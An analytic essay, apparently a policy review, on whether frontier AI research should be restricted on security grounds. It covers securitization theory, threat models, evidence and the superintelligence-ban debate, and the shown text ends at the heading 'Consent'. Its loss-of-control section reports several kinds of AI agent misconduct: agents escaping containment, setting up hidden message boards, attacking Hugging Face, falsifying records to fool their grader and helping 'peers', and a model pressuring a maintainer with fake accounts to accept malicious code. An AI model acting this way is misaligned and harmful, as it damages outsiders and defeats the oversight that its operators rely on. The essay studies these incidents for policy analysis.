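# Restricting frontier AI research on security grounds: the arguments, the legal tools and the costs

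## What it means to treat AI research as a security matter

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and until 2026 governments treated them much like other software firms. In June of that year, the US published Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government a first look at new models. Later that month, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. Such measures reflect a judgement that AI research is a matter of national security, as nuclear physics and cryptography were before it.

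A *restriction* is any binding or informal limit on developing, sharing or releasing AI. *Licensing* makes an activity unlawful without prior permission. *Pre-release review* means that a government tests a model before others may use it. A *freeze*, also called a moratorium or pause, stops all work of a defined kind for a set time or until conditions are met.

### From research to release

A restriction can fall at any stage in the life of a model, and a good deal depends on which.

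In the first stage, research, scientists and increasingly AI agents working under them devise algorithms and test them on small models. They mostly produce knowledge, in the form of code, papers and unwritten results known to a few people. Anyone who wants to stop work at this stage has to discourage a line of inquiry or its publication, as with the reported request that AI companies pause research on breaking encryption.

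Training turns the ideas into a model by using large clusters of chips to adjust the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns from data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A law can apply above a set amount of training compute, called a *compute threshold*, and a developer can work out before a run begins whether it will exceed that amount. A *capability threshold* depends on what a model can do in tests, so nobody can apply it until there is a model to test. Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets developers who are behind gain some of the leader's ability cheaply.

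Companies then use the new model internally for testing, coding and building its successor. If it does that last job well enough, the result is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, so that each round speeds up the next. A model can be dangerous at this stage, before its release. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on US policy, cites an internal OpenAI model that broke out of testing and, without instruction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that attack. The larger fear behind such incidents is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them.

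Most outsiders use frontier models through *hosted access*. The weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and the user receives only the model's replies. The developer can watch for misuse and switch the service off, which is why the June order could take effect so fast. Users may still find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers also offer access in tiers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI published its model GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study it. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had special arrangements for vetted cybersecurity specialists.

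Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, and no government order can recall the copies. Leicht points out that US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because filters blocked dangerous requests, and that this approach fails for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can train the model to drop its safeguards. How much a release matters depends on its *marginal risk*, the danger the model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools.

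Officials who accept a security argument at one stage tend to apply it to the others. Leicht expects them to start with open weights and then ask whether users of a hosted model might distil it, whether a paying customer might find a jailbreak, and whether a thief might steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Companies can answer only with probabilities, which Leicht doubts will satisfy an intelligence official.

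### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard theory of this shift comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority declares it one and others go along. They were more interested in this process than in how dangerous the issue is. *Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the point with road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Societies accept road accidents as a fact of life, but governments have suspended civil rights and built large surveillance programmes to fight terrorism.

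The theory has four parts. A *securitizing actor*, usually a minister or some other member of an elite, declares the threat. The *referent object* is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake, such as a state, an economy, a community or the climate. An *audience*, which may be the public or other elites, has to accept the claim, which is only a "securitizing move" until then. Acceptance makes *exceptional measures* possible, such as secrecy, special powers or force. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, adds that a persuasive securitizing speech usually names a point of no return and offers a way out.

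A recent British statement has most of these parts. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. The Prime Minister's Office published his main points the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham is the actor, and he relied on a briefing from the AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests models. The threat is recursive self-improvement. The referent object is human control over AI, and with it the authority of "elected governments serving the public". The point of no return is the "dangerous tipping point" that Burnham warned the world was nearing. The audience includes Parliament, the G20 governments and the heads of the AI companies, two of whom Burnham had spoken to that weekend.

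Burnham announced no exceptional measures. He proposed an international agreement, set up a Cabinet committee, asked companies to be open about risks, offered them independent testing and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill. Governments also use measures like these on issues unrelated to security. In the theory's terms, he made a securitizing move but combined it with ordinary politics, and it is too early to know how the audience will respond.

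The American order of June 2026 looks almost like the reverse case, an exceptional measure delivered in a letter to one company. The Copenhagen theory fits this less well because it is built around public speech. Later scholars, often called the Paris School, have argued that issues also become security matters through routine, including paperwork, surveillance technology and the working habits of security professionals. Much of what has happened to AI looks like that. Leicht describes US officials letting developers know that they would like a say in releases, and developers going along although no law requires it. In such cases, the audience that officials have to persuade is a handful of executives.

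*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a conceptual paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that people who work directly with a technology have a concrete picture of it, which makes abstract talk of threats less persuasive. When a state puts the research behind security clearances, fewer people have such a picture and the threat becomes easier to believe. If this is right, secrecy strengthens the belief used to justify it. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and surveys of which claims about threats audiences accept would be a better test.

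### A study of 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this kind of language in the United States. They gathered 25 "speech acts", meaning public texts by people or bodies with the standing to shape debate, from government, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. For the government texts, they searched departmental websites for documents that dealt explicitly with AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. The technical group included statements by the Center for AI Safety and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness". The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*. They used the program Atlas.ti to tag passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They started with a list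 of codes based on theory and extended it after a first reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

The study found two kinds of security language in the 25 government texts. Threat language names an enemy, calls for urgent action and justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. Risk language describes conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. "Regulation" was coded together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" was coded together with "adversary" 18 times. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation"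 20.32%. Two of the texts used neither kind of language and treated AI as an ordinary policy matter.

Scientists mostly spoke of a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing scholars call *macrosecuritization*. Aschenbrenner was an exception because he focused on protecting the "free world" and cast China as its rival.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells name rivalry between states and the mandates of defence bodies as drivers of threat language. They trace risk language more to administrative agencies that already have regulatory tools, and talk of humanity more to scientists who see a danger that crosses borders. They also suspect that the party in power matters, since the threat texts date mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk texts mostly from Joe Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

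They argue for the following consequences but do not measure them. Security language widens the range of policies that the public will tolerate. It can draw in the military and speed up a race between states, which makes agreements harder to reach. It can also have accidental benefits. If Washington makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft, terrorists will find it harder to get them too. Their most useful observation for anyone drafting a rule is that a duty to report large training runs and test results, which resembles rules that drug and aircraft makers already follow, needs no securitization. A regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every system above some capability would probably need a security case first.

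The sample supports little more than this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents for their discussion of security or risk. Unsurprisingly, "security" was the most frequent code (1,367 instances), but the count doesn't measure how common such talk is in American politics at large. A long commission report also contributes far more to the totals than the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The Copenhagen account counts an attempt at securitization as successful only if it persuades its audience, which the study did not measure. The texts are all American and predate the events of 2025 and 2026. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, finds that all three use the words safety, risk and accountability, but their institutions mean different things by them. In China, for instance, security includes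 social stability and control of information.

### Security, safety and ethics

The same risk can be described in several ways, and the description strongly influences who handles it. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in software could be called a security, safety or ethical problem. If it is a *security* problem, the question is who might use it against the country. That falls to intelligence agencies, defence ministries and export control officials, who are used to classifying information, limiting access and blocking transfers. If it is a *safety* problem, the question is how the system fails, how often, and how many people get hurt when it does. Standards bodies and industry regulators handle such problems with tests, incident reports and limits on acceptable risk. If it is an *ethical* problem, the questions are whether anyone should build it, who bears the harm and who had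 a say. Those tend to go to legislatures, courts and ethics committees, and to lead to measures such as impact assessments, rights of appeal and bans on particular uses.

These descriptions can change. RUSI notes that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and that its American counterpart also turned towards national security. It also recalls a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute appeared to be about which uses were right or wrong, but it led the government to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is a security label. President Trump later said that the company was no longer a national security threat.

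A security label can also be used to argue against restriction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how AI companies used the language of national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served security. According to the paper, once leadership in AI counts as national security, almost any regulation seems to help a rival.

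Three American bodies come up again and again in this field:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency; it has a key role in the government's voluntary model testing and, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, wants to see every model.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models; according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Some recent documents call it CAISSI, as does FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
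- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial technology with military uses.

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*. The Commerce Department can also privately notify one company that it now needs an export licence, using an *"is informed" letter*.

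### Whether security talk weakens safety

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that framing AI as a security matter makes it less safe, for civilians as well as soldiers. They begin with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts should only measure risk and that a democratic society must decide how much of it to bear. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper bound of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Starr proposed this kind of analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

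No society has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have used their own judgement instead, and that they cite a race with China to justify a looser limit. In the process, terms with a settled engineering meaning, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", become vaguer. This harms civilians because military safety standards can set a precedent for civilian ones, so weak evidence accepted for a weapons system may later be accepted for a power grid.

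They present that last step as a possibility, and readers should treat it as one. The objection is also mainly to haste, so it applies strongly to a government that cites China as a reason to rush models into service, and much less to an order that holds a model back. But a restriction can do related damage if it uses a secret standard where a public one could have been used. RUSI makes this complaint about Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews.

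Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the gravest risks as speculative, which was easier to do in early 2025. Leicht replies that the national security risks are "very real" whatever one thinks of the rhetoric. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Leicht cites Anthropic models that launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments. Leicht is not enthusiastic about state control, and expects power to shift towards intelligence agencies unless civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators keep some of it. RUSI, despite its criticism, also accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention.

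Securitization theory does not deny that threats can be real. The E-IR chapter applies the theory to European leaders' speeches about the Islamic State group, and states explicitly that scholars who do this are not denying that the group carried out attacks. A minister's use of emergency language is therefore not evidence that the emergency is invented. Floyd, in *Emergency Politics*, asks when states are morally obliged to use exceptional measures, given that they lack the resources to treat every threat that way. A government could be right that a model is dangerous but wrong that only an exceptional measure will deal with it.

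## Testing the security argument

People who call frontier AI a threat to national security can mean at least four things. Criminals or terrorists might use a model to do harm. A rival state might steal a model or copy its abilities. AI systems might act against their operators' intentions, with nobody able to stop them. Or competition over AI might make war more likely. Each claim involves a different series of steps from model to harm and supports a different restriction. For example, if a rival is stealing models, that is a reason to guard the weights, not to halt research.

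### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The chain of events from an AI model to a damaging cyberattack is short. A model becomes able to find and exploit flaws in software. Someone with bad intentions gains access to it, perhaps by downloading an open-weight model or by finding a jailbreak like the one behind the June 2026 order. That person then mounts attacks they couldn't have mounted before, and the victims fail to repair the flaws in time.

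There is good evidence for the first step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated corporate network in 6 out of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the same job would take human experts about 20 hours. The last step is the weakest, because defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. The argument therefore supports controlling who gets a model and when, with vetted defenders ahead of the public, more than stopping development. It also supports caution about open weights.

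A biological attack takes more steps. Somebody has to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result without getting caught. AI adds to the danger only if it helps with a step that currently stops people, and most of the dispute is about the laboratory work. According to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025, though answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

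*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such scores translate into laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being told which methods or materials to use.

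Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because so few people finished, the planned comparison could detect little, so the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no effect, but it makes a very large one unlikely.

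The models may have helped so little because participants lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people get only from practice, or because the models gave bad advice. The difference matters for policy because better models would fix the advice but not the lack of practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often been wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Both pieces come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and neither is a new trial. Nobody can say how much the better advice helps until somebody repeats the experiment with current models.

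The evidence is less reassuring for work done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. Automation may also make laboratory work less of a barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still prepared the chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and AutoDNA's builders did not test whether novices could use it to do dangerous work.

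Even a large improvement in novices' skills would not raise the danger by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests they expect the other steps to stop many people.

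If the biological claim is right, it supports filters on dangerous biological requests, checks on who may use the most capable biology tools, and limits on publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. Governments can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, without restricting AI. A halt to general AI research would be a very broad response to a problem in one field.

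### Marginal risk

The internet-only group in the trial was there to measure marginal risk, in this case what the models added to ordinary web searches. The framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* set out six steps for judging the misuse of open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
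2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Show how much the open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They concluded that the research available at the time was too thin to show how much open models added.

A developer applied the idea before releasing a model called Beam in 2026. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, which people could already use, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The results in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) were not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly influenced them. The developer concluded only that neither model gives novices material help, but the study was too small to support even that, because it could easily have missed a real effect.

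The choice of baseline also matters. If every developer compares its model with the latest one already available, each release may add little danger while the total keeps rising. A regulator can detect this by also comparing what people can do with each new model to what they could do at some fixed date.

Suppose a government withholds a model for six months, but a rival releases an equally capable one after three. Suppose also that releasing such a model to the public leads to ten serious cyberattacks a month. Without the restriction, there would be 60 attacks in six months. The restriction prevents the 30 attacks in the first three months but none of the 30 in the next three, since attackers use the rival's model instead.

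The answer changes if defenders use the delay to repair flaws. Suppose they have the model from the start and each month repair a fifth of the flaws it can find, and attacks fall in proportion. Without a restriction, there are 10 attacks in the first month, then 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, for a total of 30. With a restriction, attackers have to wait until the fourth month, when only two-fifths of the flaws are left, so there are 4 attacks, then 2, then none, for a total of 6.

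| Who repairs the flaws | Attacks without the restriction | Attacks with it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 30 (50%) |
| Defenders, from the first month | 30 | 6 | 24 (80%) |
| Defenders, but only once such a model is public | 30 | 24, then 6 after the six months | None |

The last row describes a restriction that also keeps the model from defenders. They start repairing software three months late, and the same 30 attacks happen three months later. An official who withholds a model because of its cyber abilities therefore needs a plan for getting it to the people who repair software.

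These numbers are invented, and real cases will be messier. Some protection remains after the third month if the rival offers only hosted access with good filters, but almost none remains if it publishes the weights. Delay also helps less in biology, where "repair" means things like vaccines and better detection of outbreaks, which usually take much longer than a software update. The three months may also depend on the restriction, because a rival that catches up partly by distilling the leader's model will take longer if it can't use that model.

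### Theft and distillation

A state's companies or spies can acquire a rival's AI mainly by stealing its weights or by distilling the model, which means training their own model on its answers. Distillation requires only an account and a great many questions, but it transfers only part of the model's ability. Either method damages security only if the acquiring state gains something it could not soon have developed itself, has enough chips to use it, and then uses it for military, intelligence or other hostile purposes.

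Most of the public evidence is about distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). They are right that it is common, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and the officials' defence does not address that restriction.

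The security argument is weakest on how much distillation matters. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anonymous remarks can't settle this. A better test would be whether the gap, now a matter of months for open-weight models, widens when American companies cut off the accounts they suspect of distillation.

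If the claim is true, it supports tighter security at data centres, checks on customers and limits on suspicious bulk use. It supports a halt to research only if developers cannot protect their weights. In that case, a rival might soon obtain any dangerous model that an American company trained, and it would make sense to wait. But the case for waiting would end once the data centres were secure.

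### Loss of control

Here the chain starts inside the developer's own systems, where an AI agent adopts an aim or method that its operators did not intend. The agent is capable enough to act on it, gets out of the environment meant to contain it, and does serious damage before anybody can stop it. The evidence came mostly from theory and artificial tests until July 2026, when there were two real incidents.

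According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the first incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task involving a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to compromise an internal service that supplied agents with software. A few days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some of the agents had reached the internet.

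OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board and got out again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

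The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been trying to complete impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. These agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the marking program worked. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". Some also falsified parts of their own records. Where they gave a reason, it was always to deceive the automated marker, not people.

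The second incident took place at UK AISI, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5, used in 43 of the 122 runs, accounted for nine of those 10. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Mythos 5 had not broken out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI had also switched off the developer's cyber filters and had not told the model to leave outsiders alone.

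Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the scene without a real internet connection. They edited the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. With enough of these, Mythos 5 mostly agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task without being asked this, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section telling it not to.

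They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fake.

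These incidents are strong evidence for the early steps of the chain. The last step, from agents that break rules to agents that nobody can stop, is the weakest. AISI ended its runs within about an hour of discovering the attack, and Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July. One of OpenAI's mistakes was that its staff underestimated how serious an alert was, which a company can fix. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is more worried. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one.

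The loss-of-control claim supports a power to stop a particular run, and duties to contain and monitor models during training and testing. Those duties would have to cover models that a developer never intends to release, like the one that caused most of the damage in the OpenAI case. Two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. The case for a freeze on training stronger models also assumes that containment will fall behind as models improve. The July events make this more plausible, but they also involved failures that developers could have avoided with the security methods they already had.

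### Military instability

The fourth claim is that one country's lead in AI could provoke a rival into dangerous action. If the rival believes the lead will soon bring a decisive military advantage, it may decide that acting now is safer than waiting. It might sabotage the leader's data centres, start a conflict while it still has a chance, or rush unreliable systems into its own armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that tried to dominate AI would face sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. But the threat could also start a war if one side misjudged the other's progress.

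The doubtful step in the chain is from a lead in AI to a decisive advantage. Armed forces have to turn a better model into better weapons, intelligence or planning before the rival catches up, which is hard if the lead lasts only months. A method for breaking a rival's encryption would work faster, which is one reason recent AI findings on encryption alarm governments. However, the chain continues as long as the rival believes in the advantage, so a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one. No state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop its AI research. The evidence is mostly theory and comparison with earlier arms races, and it is much thinner than the evidence for the other three claims.

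If the danger is real, it supports verifiable agreements that bind both sides, and promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. It is a weak argument for a freeze by one country, which might reassure the rival but might also let it take the lead, leaving the country that froze in the rival's former position. Making the research secret could increase the danger, because the rival would have to guess how far it had advanced.

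### Tests, incidents and secret evidence

A test can prove that a model can do something under stated conditions. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the cyber range, for example, prove that it can do the task. It is much harder to prove that a model can't do something, because a better-prepared tester might succeed where the first one failed, and some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Trials with people come closer to measuring real effects, but they are slow. Results from the 2025 biology trial came out in February 2026, when newer models were already available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months. It adds that nobody knows whether they overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world, and that studying how much AI helps experts will need new trial designs.

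An incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory exercise, but it does not show how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like those of July. The search found four in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, all during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and the models could have done little harm in most of the others, so it would be wrong to put the risk at one in 120 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four cases.

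It also matters who controls the records. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, and its investigators stand by their conclusions. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. The two sides also limited the investigation to seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. About 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and suggested that after a sufficiently severe incident, the law should force companies to accept an investigation with the sort of access American air crash investigators have. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated in depth, according to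 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Classified findings can be better than either kind of public evidence. An intelligence agency may have intercepted a plan to steal model weights, or have a working demonstration of an attack that would be reckless to publish. But outsiders have only the officials' word for it. How much that should persuade them depends on how often officials would make such a claim if it were false.

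Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous in the way alleged. Officials would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 30% of the time if it were not, because they are cautious or want the powers that come with an announcement. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If a reviewer who sees the evidence stops most false alarms, so that officials announce the danger only 5% of the time when it is not real, the same announcement should raise the estimate to about 82%. Most of the increase from 20% to 82% comes from adding the reviewer, even though the public still sees none of the evidence.

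A judge with a security clearance could test the security argument, as could a legislative committee, the developer's own engineers or another country's experts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the American findings on encryption as new and valid. A close ally that relies on an American briefing is less independent than a court, but its confirmation is still some evidence. Outsiders can also check whether officials are hurrying to protect their own systems, as they should be if they are telling the truth about a flaw.

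Officials can keep a method secret and still state which of the four threats they have in mind, what the model adds to existing tools, and who outside their agency has examined the evidence. AISI published an account of the July attack within about a week, in which it described what the agent had done and admitted AISI's own mistakes. If an agency refers only to national security in general terms, outsiders have no good reason to change their views much.

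## Testing the ethical argument

Most societies allow dams, aircraft and vaccines even though they put people at risk, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough to decide whether anyone may build it. The ethical arguments for restricting AI are about who may impose such a risk, on whom, and who gets a say in the decision. The Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence* includes several of these arguments.

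### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, prompting headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

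The introduction to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. Legislators would have to choose between the two, and a ban with its threshold at "most" would apply a good deal earlier.

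The signatories are an unusual mix, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, quotes another supporter, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, who sees no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe. By the autumn of 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 134,015 signatures. The worry deserves to be taken seriously because so many people from rival camps share it, but their agreement doesn't make the proposal workable.

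The Statement is narrower than the Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the Statement as not restricting ordinary AI development. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says in the press release that it is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement still calls for a freeze until two conditions are met.

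The main objection is that there is no test for either condition, scientific consensus or public buy-in. It is unclear how many scientists make a consensus, in which fields, and whether it matters if they work for the companies. It is also unclear which public's buy-in is needed and how to measure it. The Institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans wanted proof of safety first, might count, or it might take an election.

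Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, makes a related argument in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with the Institute's co-founder hosted by Shapira. Ball argues that nobody can establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If he is right, nobody can meet the first condition while the prohibition holds, unless the law lets some approved group do the building. That group would have a monopoly, which Ball also considers dangerous.

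According to Mowshowitz, Tegmark replies that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Tegmark also argues that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to persuade independent experts that a system's harms are acceptably small. He says the builder of a nuclear reactor must similarly calculate that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. Ball answers that aviation regulators mostly check parts and procedures against known standards, and that no comparable standards exist for a system that can do almost anything.

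The child labour reply is a fair defence of the Statement as a declaration of aims. The second reply changes the proposal by replacing a scientific consensus with a regulator's decision and dropping public buy-in. The result is a licensing scheme, as Ball remarks in the debate. Anyone who wants to turn the Statement into law has to decide who certifies each condition, by what majority, and what happens if opinion later reverses.

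### Consent

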